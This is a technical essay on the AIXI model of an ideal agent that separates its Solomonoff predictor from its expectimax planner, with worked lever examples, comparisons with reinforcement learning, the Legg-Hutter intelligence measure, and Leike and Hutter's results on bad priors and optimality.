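# Separating prediction from planning in AIXI and other idealized agents

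## How AIXI combines prediction with planning

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. It starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns about them from what it perceives, and at every step takes the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its life. Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, by combining two theories that had developed separately. One was Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the early 1960s, which describes an ideal way to predict a sequence of data. The other was sequential decision theory, which finds the best actions for an agent that already knows how the world will respond. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) traces this second theory to John von Neumann and Richard Bellman.

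No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, calls it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence and compares its distance from working systems to that between thermodynamics and a recipe for a combustion engine. AIXI's predictor and planner are also unusually easy to separate because they appear in different parts of a one-line formula, so one can ask what each contributes and whether either would be much use alone.

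### The loop of actions and percepts

At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment then returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, made up of an observation and a reward. The observation might be a camera image. The reward is a number, and nonzero rewards can be rare. In chess, for example, the reward could be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of actions and percepts.

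An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the agent's percepts for any sequence of its actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ for the probability of the percepts $e_1 \dots e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1 \dots a_t$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which the environment assigns no probability. The one restriction is that a percept may depend on everything that came before it but not on later actions. AIXI does not require the stronger assumptions made in most work on learning agents, for instance that situations recur and that old mistakes eventually stop mattering.

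AIXI receives its reward from outside, as part of the percept. Hutter (2003) explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that this is because humans will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate to the agent what is good, not the other way round.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

Set actions aside for a moment and consider only a stream of symbols $x_1 x_2 x_3 \dots$ whose next member one wants to predict. Solomonoff's idea was to feed a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealized computer that can run any program, with the results of fair coin flips in place of a program. A particular program of length $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The probability that the machine's output starts with the string $x$ is therefore

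$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $x*$ stands for $x$ followed by anything. These weights form the universal prior. Every program that fits the data stays in the sum, and each additional bit of length halves a program's weight. Short programs dominate, so $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$, where the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. A string of a million ones has a very short program. A random string typically has none much shorter than itself.

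The predicted probability of the next symbol is $M(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = M(x_{1:t})/M(x_{<t})$, where $x_{<t}$ is everything seen before step $t$. Each new symbol rules out the programs whose output disagrees with it. The remaining programs keep their relative weights, and there is no separate training procedure.

How well does this work? Suppose that a program of $K$ bits generates the true sequence. At each step the predictor gives the true next symbol some probability $a$ and so falls short of certainty by $1-a$. Since $1-a \le -\ln a$, the shortfalls up to step $n$ add up to at most the sum of the terms $-\ln M(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. That sum collapses to $-\ln M(x_{1:n})$, because the product of the step-by-step predictions is the probability of the whole string. And $M(x_{1:n})$ is at least $2^{-K}$, because the true program is one of the terms in it. The result, which *A Philosophical Treatise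 of Universal Induction* (2011) sets out, is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr) \le K \ln 2.$$

For a sequence generated by a 1,000-bit program, the gaps between 1 and the probability the predictor assigns to each true symbol add up to at most 693 over an infinite future. The predictor can therefore assign the true symbol a probability below one half no more than 1,386 times.

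Solomonoff proved a similar bound for data with real randomness. If a computable probability rule $\mu$ generates a sequence of bits, then the expected squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all time, are at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant. Because this sum is finite, the differences must shrink to zero. The proof assumes only that the source of the data is computable. The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur.

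### Environments that respond

Some decisions do not affect what is being predicted. Taking an umbrella does not change the weather, so a good forecast is enough to decide whether to take one. But a wrong medical treatment may kill the patient. Hutter calls settings like the umbrella example passive, and in the original statement of the theory he showed that they reduce to induction. Games and optimization do not, because the agent's actions affect the data it will see.

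His extension turns each hypothesis into an interactive program. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, describe the mechanics: one puts the actions one after another on the machine's input tape, and after each action waits for the machine to print a percept. The weighted sum then becomes

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

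This is $M$ conditioned on actions. It turns the universal predictor into a world model, which gives probabilities for the percepts under any sequence of actions, whether the agent has taken them or is only considering them.

The convergence proof carries over almost unchanged. Hutter remarks that the actions are "pure spectators" in the proof, meaning that whatever the agent does, its predictions for the actions it takes approach the true probabilities. But the actions matter once the agent uses the predictions to choose them, and accurate prediction then no longer guarantees the best actions. An agent that never tries an action may never collect the data that would correct its predictions about that action.

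### The formula, from the inside out

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. At step $k$ of a lifetime of $m$ steps, AIXI takes the action

$$\underset{a_k}{\arg\max}\,\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\,\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\,\sum_{e_m}\;\Bigl[\,r_k+\dots+r_m\,\Bigr]\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The innermost sum, on the far right, predicts. It takes one complete imagined course of events and adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce exactly those percepts in response to exactly those actions. The percepts run from step 1, so a program must also reproduce the agent's actual past to count at all. That requirement is where the learning happens. (The weights are not yet probabilities. To make them so, one would divide by the total weight of the past, which is the same number for every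 action under consideration and does not affect the choice.)

The square bracket contains the goal, which is the sum of rewards along the imagined future. It is the only part of the formula that ranks some percepts above others. One could replace it with a different function of the percepts without changing the innermost sum to its right. But each reward $r_i$ is also part of the percept $e_i$, and the percepts appear under that innermost sum, so the predictor has to forecast rewards just as it forecasts camera images.

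Everything to the left of the bracket plans. The alternation of maxima and sums is expectimax, a relative of the minimax search in chess programs, with an average over percepts where minimax has the opponent's best reply. One can also write it as a recursion that starts from the end of life and works backwards. Let $V(h)$ be the best expected total of future rewards after history $h$. Then

$$V(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid h, a)\,\bigl[\,r + V(hae)\,\bigr],$$

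where $hae$ is the history with the new action and percept attached, $r$ is the reward in $e$, and $V$ is zero after step $m$. The order of the operations matters. The maximum over the next action stands inside the average over the current percept, so the plan is a set of conditional choices: if this happens, do that.

Hutter first derives this recursion for an agent that knows the true environment $\mu$, and notes that this step is unremarkable because it is ordinary sequential decision theory. The new step is to replace $\mu$ with $\xi$. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI more briefly as the optimal policy in the mixture environment, which is the weighted average of all the environments AIXI considers possible.

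A designer still has to choose the machine $U$, the sets of actions and percepts, and the horizon, which is how far ahead rewards count. Hutter regards only the horizon as a serious choice. He gives the example of a chess player that is rewarded only at the end of each game. With a horizon of one move, it plays very badly, however well it predicts. For agents without a fixed lifetime, the designer can discount later rewards instead, but Genewein and colleagues note that no discount rate is uniquely correct.

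### An example with two levers

Expectimax is easiest to understand with two hypotheses instead of all programs. At each step, an agent pulls one of two levers. Lever L always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever R either always gives 1, with probability 0.3, or always gives 0. One pull of R reveals which.

With one step left, L is worth 0.5 and R is worth 0.3. With two steps, an agent that starts with L gets 0.5, and its best next move is to pull L again, for a total of 1.0. If it starts with R, it gets a total of 2 with probability 0.3. With probability 0.7 it gets nothing from the first pull, switches to L and ends with 0.5. The expected total is $0.6 + 0.35 = 0.95$, so L is still the better first pull. With three steps, starting with L is worth 1.5 and starting with R is worth $0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.6$, so the agent should pull R first.

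| Steps to go | Value of starting with L | Value of starting with R | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | L |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 | L |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | R |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.25 | R |

The predictions are the same in every row. Only the horizon differs, and it changes the action.

Starting with R is better only because the agent can react to the first result and its predictor treats R's outcomes as correlated. If the agent had to fix all three moves in advance, its best plan would be to pull L every time, with an expected reward of 1.5, compared with 1.3 for R followed by two pulls of L and 0.9 for R every time. If R instead yielded 1 with probability 0.3 independently at each step, the forecast for the first pull would be the same, but L would be better at every horizon because pulling R would reveal nothing about later pulls.

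AIXI's formula contains no bonus for novelty. Gaining information raises an action's score only to the extent that later choices can use that information, so the agent stops experimenting once it is sure enough of its environment.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

Calculating $M(x)$ exactly would require knowing which programs will eventually print $x$, and no general procedure can determine that. A computer can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running more programs for longer. The predictions, which are ratios of such numbers, are limit computable, which means that an algorithm can produce guesses that converge on the right answer, though nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are.

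Adding the planner makes the agent harder to compute. Hutter's 2012 overview described AIXI as limit computable too, but Leike and Hutter later proved that it is not when it has an infinite horizon and uses the original definition of value. One obstacle is that when two actions have equal value, either will do, but establishing that they are equal may take forever. Another is that the original definition of value counts only futures in which the percepts never stop. Defining value by a recursion like the one above, and accepting actions within a small margin of the best, yields a limit-computable agent.

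By the same analysis, an agent that knows a computable environment can calculate near-optimal actions in finite time. The difficulty comes from planning over a mixture that the agent can only approximate. Hutter also constructed a bounded variant, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of up to $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Its computing time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$, and $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$ when $l = 100$.

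### The same division in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the field that studies how to learn good policies from rewards, has long had a practical version of this division. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe it for Markov decision processes, which are environments where the next state depends only on the present state $s$ and the action $a$. A model-based method works in two stages. First it estimates the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, in the simplest case by counting how often state $s'$ followed when the agent took action $a$ in state $s$. Then it runs a planning algorithm on the estimate, typically by solving Bellman's equation

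$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Bigl[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\Bigr],$$

where $R$ is the expected immediate reward and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. AIXI's recursion has the same shape if one reads the entire history as the state. The price of that reading is that no state ever occurs twice, which makes a table of counts useless. AIXI needs a predictor that can generalize from a past it will never see again.

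AIXI also differs from the standard two-stage method in that it accounts for its uncertainty when it plans, while the standard method treats the estimated model as if it were accurate. In the lever example, a planner that is certain each pull of R independently has a 30 percent chance of paying never pulls R. The remedy, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to include the agent's own probabilities in the state, so that it plans for what it will learn as well as what will happen. Solving this larger problem exactly usually takes far too much computation.

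Model-free methods skip the model. Q-learning, the best-known one, stores a single number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, its estimate of the total discounted reward after that choice. When action $a$ in state $s$ brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it applies the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr],$$

with a small step size $\eta$. To act, it picks the action with the largest number. As *World Models* (2026) puts the contrast, such systems use a learned rule directly where a planner would search through hypothetical futures.

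$Q$-values don't include a separate record of what leads to what. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a table of $Q$ has 10,000 entries, while a full table of transition probabilities has 10 million. The $Q$ table is smaller because each entry combines dynamics, reward and horizon into one number. Imagine a model-free learner that has played many two-step lever games, each with a fresh R. It would hold the numbers 1.0 and 0.95 for its first move, but it couldn't work out from them that it should choose R in a three-step game. It would have to learn that from new games, whereas a planner with the model would redo the sum. Chen and colleagues say that one of the main attractions of model-based methods is that one can often reuse a learned model for a new task without further interaction with the environment.

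They also report that, for finite tables of states, model-based methods make the best possible use of limited data in all three settings they study (a simulator, live interaction and a fixed log of past experience). Standard Q-learning uses data less efficiently in some regimes. Whether any model-free method can match this data efficiency while still using less memory is an open problem. A method is classed as model-based or model-free by what its designer builds in, which may differ from what a trained network ends up containing. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points to navigation agents that were trained without a model but seem to have formed internal maps.

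### Three claims to test

Genewein and colleagues go some way toward drawing general lessons from AIXI's formula. They report that most of the difficult work in AIXI could in principle move into the predictor, and they describe explicit planning as something that the AIXI "recipe" would add to an increasingly universal predictor to get a general agent. These statements make three distinct claims, and none of them follows from AIXI's definition alone.

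One argument for locating AIXI's generality in its predictor is that the sum over all programs covers every computable environment, while expectimax is an old, generic routine that can be written in half a line. But that short routine does a great deal of computation, because it examines every possible sequence of actions and percepts to the end of the agent's life, which no real planner can do.

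Removing the maxima from AIXI's equation leaves an expression that still forecasts the consequences of any given action but doesn't choose one. In principle, then, one could build a general predictor, use it as it is, and decide later whether to add a planner. Whether the planner is also optional in trained systems depends on whether prediction and planning can be separated when nobody has written them as separate terms, and on how easily a planner can be added back.

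In AIXI's equation, the bracketed rewards define the goal and the innermost sum gives the predictions. Changing only the rewards lets the agent use the same knowledge for a different goal. But an agent's goal affects its actions, and its actions affect the data it learns from. A world model learned while pursuing one goal may therefore be accurate about the wrong things for another.

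## Whether AIXI's definition places generality in the predictor

Consider two copies of AIXI, one that has spent its life playing chess and one that has spent it steering a robot. Both choose actions by the same alternation of maxima and sums. They differ only in their histories, which have ruled out different programs and so lead to different forecasts. Whatever the first copy has learned about chess affects its behaviour through the predictor. (The predictor's rule is fixed too, since it is always the same sum over programs. But its output depends on the data, while the planner handles any set of forecasts in the same way.)

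Hutter gives another reason to look for generality in the predictor. He argues that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, along with the NP-complete problems, a large family of hard search problems. Driving a car or surviving in nature would not become trivial, because it is difficult even to say precisely what those problems are. A chess program starts with the complete rules and only has to search, but nobody can write down the complete rules of traffic, weather and other drivers, so an agent has to learn them. In AIXI, the predictor is the part that learns from experience.

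### One planner for four kinds of problem

Hutter also shows how several standard problems fit the same scheme. In sequence prediction, each action is a guess at the next bit, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. In a two-player game, the opponent's moves are the observations, and the reward comes at the end. To minimize an unknown function $f$, the agent picks an input $y$ and gets the reward $-f(y)$. In supervised learning, the agent observes pairs, such as objects with their labels, and has to complete a pair whose label is missing.

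If the agent knows the true environment, the same fixed planner produces the right strategy for each problem. In sequence prediction, it picks the most probable bit. Against a perfect opponent, it plays minimax without being programmed to, because the agent predicts that the opponent will always find the best reply.

Hutter's results are weaker when the universal predictor replaces the known environment. His account of how AIXI would learn chess is informal. He could prove only that a version of AIXI that looks one step ahead makes at most about $2^K$ wrong guesses on a sequence generated by a program of $K$ bits, whereas the bounds for Solomonoff's predictor grow in proportion to $K$. He suspected that a much better bound holds, since he could not construct a sequence on which AIXI did so badly. Nine years later, in his overview of the field, he still called the rigorous results on AIXI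 as a predictor weak and limited.

Sequence prediction also requires the least planning of the four kinds of problem. Because it is passive, the agent can just maximize the next reward. This doesn't work for function minimization. Hutter's example has two inputs, 0 and 1, and four possible function values, 1 to 4, with all 16 functions equally likely. Suppose the agent tries input 0 and gets the value 2. The expected value at input 1 is 2.5, so an agent that looks one step ahead keeps choosing 0 forever. But with four tries left, staying with 0 gives a total of 8, while testing input 1 once and then keeping the better input gives an average total of $2.5 + 3 \times 1.75 = 7.75$. As in the lever example, the two agents differ only in their horizon. One planner can handle all four kinds of problem only if it looks far enough ahead.

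### Knowledge, competence and pursuit

"Generality" can mean at least three things here. Generality of knowledge is the ability to predict well in a wide range of environments. Generality of competence is the ability to get good results in them. Self-directed pursuit means working toward a goal across all of these environments without waiting for someone to set each task.

The argument from the fixed planner supports placing AIXI's knowledge in the predictor, but it gives less support for placing its competence there. If two copies of AIXI have the same horizon and differ in skill, the difference must come from what they have learned. Both could still depend on the planner for their skill, as every house fire depends on oxygen, even though oxygen rarely explains why one house burned down and the next one didn't.

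### What the Legg-Hutter measure rewards

The best-known formal definition of general intelligence is about competence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight, as in the universal prior.

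Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for the accuracy of the agent's forecasts. An agent that has a perfect predictor but picks its actions with a random number generator follows the uniformly random policy. They put this policy at the bottom of their scale, apart from agents that are trying to do badly. Its score isn't zero, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does, but the predictor adds nothing to it.

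A planner without a general predictor also scores poorly on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. Their example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which searches very well but plays only chess. The measure sums performance over infinitely many environments and gives complex ones less weight. Chess is just one of these environments and is fairly complex, so it adds very little to the sum.

They also describe a series of simple agents, in which better prediction and better planning each raise the score. The most basic agent keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It usually takes the action with the best expected next reward and acts at random a tenth of the time. It fails in a game that pays whenever its action differs from its previous one, because its table doesn't include previous actions. Adding them fixes this, but the improved agent still fails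 in a game based on a playground slide. At step $k$, sliding down pays $2^{-k}$, resting at the bottom pays a sixteenth of that, and climbing pays nothing. An agent that considers only the next reward rests, and resting forever earns a total of 1/16, while alternately climbing and sliding earns 1/3. A final agent uses the same kind of table but adds up the next two rewards, so it chooses to climb.

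A test of prediction alone would measure something different. The C-Test, by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, consists of sequences such as a, d, g, j, graded by complexity, and the test-taker has to supply the next item (here, m). Legg and Hutter see it as the counterpart of Solomonoff induction, as their own measure is of AIXI. Their main criticism is that it covers only passive environments, while success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". They make the same point about knowledge by asking whether a library is intelligent. Hutter's later overview links prediction and action more closely. It describes a contest for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, which is based on the idea that compressing well is closely related to predicting well and ultimately to acting intelligently. Legg and Hutter had earlier mentioned the objection that a powerful compressor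 might not easily translate into a general-purpose AI.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, that motivates the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The scores also depend on the choice of universal machine. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Despite these objections, the predictor with random actions gets the same score as the random agent under any weights.

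The case for placing generality in the predictor doesn't extend to AIXI's pursuit of reward, which comes from the maxima and the bracketed rewards in its equation. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without an objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they say its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. AIXI itself is only partly self-directed. It seeks reward at every step without prompting, but the environment determines what earns reward. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal, which may only want treats but will learn whatever trick brings them.

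### AIXI as an upper bound

AIXI has the highest possible $\Upsilon$, which is expected because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. Genewein and colleagues use this maximum as the top of a scale. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with roughly the abilities of a median human, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. Increasingly powerful ASIs could approach AIXI, but none could reach it, because AIXI is incomputable.

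They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a model's architecture together with its training method. Comparing it with a trained language model would require giving AIXI the same training data first. Even then, a more specialized system might do better on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI is sure to win only when the set is broad enough. They also say they don't use the score literally, and acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one.

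The bound applies to the whole agent. An agent with AIXI's predictor but a planner that looked only one step ahead would fall short of it, as the slide shows.

### The cost of exact planning

The planner seems trivial partly because the definition puts no limit on computation. With 10 possible actions, 10 possible percepts and 10 steps to go, expectimax has to evaluate $(10 \times 10)^{10} = 10^{20}$ possible futures, which would take about 3,200 years at a billion per second. Hutter has a much larger agent in mind. It might receive camera images and produce images as its actions, which he takes to mean about $2^{65536}$ combinations of action and percept at every step, a number with almost 20,000 digits. It would live for about four billion steps.

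Some problems require planning but no learning. A travelling salesman wants the shortest round trip through a set of towns and can work out the length of any route, but 20 towns allow about $6 \times 10^{16}$ round trips. An agent that knew the distances and used AIXI's planner would give the best route immediately, because the formula includes a complete search. Hutter calls this "solution" unacceptable from a performance perspective.

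Genewein and colleagues observe that brute-force search fails in virtually all domains beyond toy problems, including chess. Progress has come from more efficient search, using heuristics, simplified models and estimates of the reward a situation will lead to. A planner that relies on these no longer applies one fixed rule in every environment. It has to select which futures to examine, and in an unfamiliar domain it would have to learn how. So when computation is limited, general competence requires generality in the planner as well as the predictor.

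One can reasonably treat an estimate of future reward as a prediction and assign it to the predictor, but this gives the predictor part of the planner's job. The argument from the fixed planner depended on a clean division between the two, so it is no longer persuasive once that division moves.

The amount of computation planning requires doesn't show that generality lies in the planner either. Solomonoff's sum is also a single short rule, and it is incomputable. Each half of AIXI looks simple when computation is unlimited. The Legg-Hutter measure deliberately ignores how much computation an agent uses, so an agent that looked up its actions in an impossibly large table would score as highly as an efficient one that behaved the same way. Legg and Hutter argue that people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems like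 a human would not count as more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

### Forecasts that depend on the agent's choice

Unlike Solomonoff's original predictor, which only continues a stream of data, AIXI's has to answer the question "what if I did this?"

A predictor can be accurate about what it passively observes and still mislead a planner. Suppose that a passive predictor has learned from a long record showing that people carried umbrellas on wet days. It correctly predicts rain when someone is carrying an umbrella. A planner that used this forecast to choose actions would leave the umbrella at home to keep the sky clear. AIXI avoids this mistake because its programs receive actions as inputs, so taking an action doesn't rule out any program.

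Hutter mentions an alternative he had not been able to rule out, in which the predictor treats the agent's actions as further random symbols and conditions on them in the usual way. In that version, just considering an action could change the forecast for things the action doesn't affect, as with the umbrella. Genewein and colleagues similarly warn that when an agent learns from records of others' behaviour, these third-person observations can lack the causal information it needs to make decisions.

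AIXI's predictor is more impressive because its general knowledge includes the effects of actions. But this also means we can learn less from the definition about prediction in the ordinary sense. AIXI's designer has already marked which symbols are actions, while a system that has only learned to continue a record may not distinguish actions from other symbols.

### Whether prediction and reward are the right concepts

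All of these arguments assume that prediction and reward are the right terms for describing a very intelligent system. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012) doubts this for minds far above the human level. He suggests that such minds might not experience time as linear, which would make prediction less central to them, and that pursuing reward might be a feature of early minds living in material scarcity. He also quotes Matt Mahoney, who names evolution, humanity and the internet as systems that already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power. In Mahoney's view, their intelligence isn't related to prediction, and none of them except perhaps evolution looks like a reward-seeking learner.

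Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative, and Mahoney's examples are open to dispute, since much of what humanity knows, from astronomy to medicine, consists of predictions. Goertzel's more practical complaint was that scaled-down versions of the theory worked only on very simple toy problems. That complaint is less convincing now that large models are trained to predict internet text, which Genewein and colleagues describe as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression. But they add that the theory of AIXI has arguably not been the main force behind modern AI.

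Goertzel accepts part of the formal approach. His variant of the Legg-Hutter measure keeps reward, but it scores systems on how efficiently they use their resources to obtain it, and it weights environments by their relevance. A planner that had to examine $10^{20}$ futures to choose one action would score lower on this measure because of the computation it used.

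## Proofs that accurate universal prediction does not guarantee the best actions

Solomonoff's convergence result carries over to AIXI, but only for the actions that AIXI takes. Leike and Hutter (2015) state this on-policy convergence in terms of value in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. While AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of the reward that policy will bring converges to the true value with probability 1. There is no comparable guarantee off-policy, for the actions AIXI considers and rejects. A planner needs accurate forecasts for those actions too, because it chooses each action by comparing it with the alternatives.

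If two programs predict the same results for everything the agent does and differ only about something it never does, the agent's observations fit both equally well, so their relative weights remain the same as in the prior.

### A lever the agent never pulls

Take the two levers again, but let the agent live forever and discount each later reward by a factor of 0.9, and let $p$ be the probability that R always pays 1 rather than 0. Pulling L forever is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$. Pulling R first is worth 10 if R pays. If it doesn't, the agent gets nothing now and goes back to L, which is worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. So the agent tries R only if

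$$10p + 4.5(1-p) > 5, \quad\text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

Suppose that $p$ is 0.05. Trying R is then worth 4.775, so the agent pulls L. L gives a reward of 0.5, as predicted, and the agent learns nothing about R. The calculation is the same at every later step, so the agent pulls L forever. If R does give 1, the agent gets only half the reward it could have had, even though it correctly predicts every reward it receives.

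The predictor gave a probability of 0.05 to something that was true, though this may have been a perfectly reasonable estimate. With correct forecasts for both levers, the same planner would have pulled R at once. But the predictor here is already ideal (imperfect ones add errors of their own), so only pulling R would have changed the estimate, and the predictor doesn't choose the actions.

Accurate prediction can also fail to produce the best actions when several agents interact. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. If the agents' hypotheses include the truth, their predictions converge to it. But their behaviour is only guaranteed to approach an equilibrium in which each agent responds best to its own beliefs, which can still be wrong about actions that no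 agent takes.

### Priors that ruin the agent but not the predictor

Leike and Hutter asked how badly AIXI can perform with a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment, if its reference machine is unfavorable. They constructed two examples.

The indifference prior is for an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. With two possible actions, the machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a list of swaps. Wherever the list has a 1, the machine replaces the agent's action with the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. All $2^m$ lists have equal weight, so each action is as likely to be swapped as not. The forecasts are then the same for every sequence of actions, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Experience doesn't change this, because past swaps give no information about the next one.

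Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural. All its programs are longer than $m$ bits, and a longer lifetime requires a new machine. They add that Solomonoff's predictor has a similar weakness, because its error bound guarantees little about the first $m$ steps if the shortest program is longer than $m$ bits.

The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing. Then add an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture for as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but pays zero forever once it deviates. Suppose this punishing environment has a weight of 0.99 and the ordinary mixture has the remaining 0.01. On a scale where a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1, deviating is worth at most

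$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01.$$

AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ whenever it expects $\pi$ to bring more than 0.01. If $\pi$ brings 0.02 at every step and some other action would in fact bring 1, AIXI stays with $\pi$. Following $\pi$ never corrects this error, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until the agent deviates, so their weights are still 0.99 and 0.01 after a million steps.

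Leike and Hutter apply this to sequence prediction, where each correct guess of a bit earns a reward of 1. If $\pi$ is a policy that guesses only every third bit correctly, AIXI with the matching prior averages a reward of 1/3 per guess, which is worse than tossing a coin. Because of on-policy convergence, AIXI learns to predict which of its own guesses will be wrong, but it still makes them. This doesn't happen with a horizon of a single step, because when $\pi$ is about to earn nothing, an action with even a small chance of a reward is better than following $\pi$.

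A passive predictor with the same kind of distorted prior would lose very little accuracy. If it gives the ordinary universal mixture a weight of 0.01, it assigns every string at least a hundredth of the probability that the ordinary mixture assigns, so the negative logarithm of that probability is larger by at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. By the argument behind Solomonoff's bound, the limit on the predictor's total shortfall over an infinite future rises by the same amount. In general, changing the reference machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the machines, and so adds only a constant to the error bound. Leike and Hutter's examples rule out any such invariance theorem for AIXI. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the data eventually outweigh a bad prior, whereas AIXI's prior also affects, through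 its actions, which data it sees.

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so requiring one can't yet rule out these priors. Markus Müller tried to derive a preferred machine from how easily machines simulate one another, but found that the distribution he needed doesn't exist. Another idea is to require short translations to and from a reference machine, though someone would still have to choose that machine. Going by Leike and Hutter's figures, this would probably exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because one of the translations takes $m$ bits. A dogmatic prior for a simple policy could still pass. In the example above, translating from the ordinary machine takes only about seven bits, and translating back takes little more than a description of the two machines and $\pi$.

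### Pareto optimality and Legg-Hutter scores

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, even one that always does nothing. If a rival did at least as well as some policy $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one, the two would have to choose different actions after some history. But some computable environment reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.

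AIXI's top score on the Legg-Hutter measure is also less informative than it looks, because it depends on the prior. A policy's score is its value in the universal mixture. AIXI maximizes this value by definition, so it comes first if the measure uses the same prior as AIXI, but it can come close to last under a different one. For example, an environment could give zero reward forever after AIXI's first action and a reward of 1 forever after any other first action. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

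Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior. When Genewein and colleagues place AIXI at the top of their scale of machine intelligence, they implicitly assume a choice of universal Turing machine, which determines the prior.

### Optimal in the long run

Hutter had already acknowledged in 2009 that AIXI lacked a convincing notion of optimality. One standard that doesn't depend on a prior is asymptotic optimality. It requires an agent to end up acting as well as one that knew the true environment $\mu$. At step $t$, the agent's shortfall is

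$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}),$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the agent's history so far, $V^\pi_\mu$ is the value of its policy from there on, and $V^*_\mu$ is the best value that any policy could still achieve. Values run from 0 to 1. Researchers use several versions of the requirement:

| Version | What must go to zero | Mistakes that may continue forever |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The shortfall, with probability 1 | Only ever smaller ones |
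| Weak | The shortfall averaged over all steps so far, with probability 1 | Serious ones, in a vanishing share of steps |
| In mean | The expected shortfall at step $t$ | Serious ones, with vanishing probability |

The agent that never pulls R fails all three. If R pays, its shortfall is 0.5 at every step.

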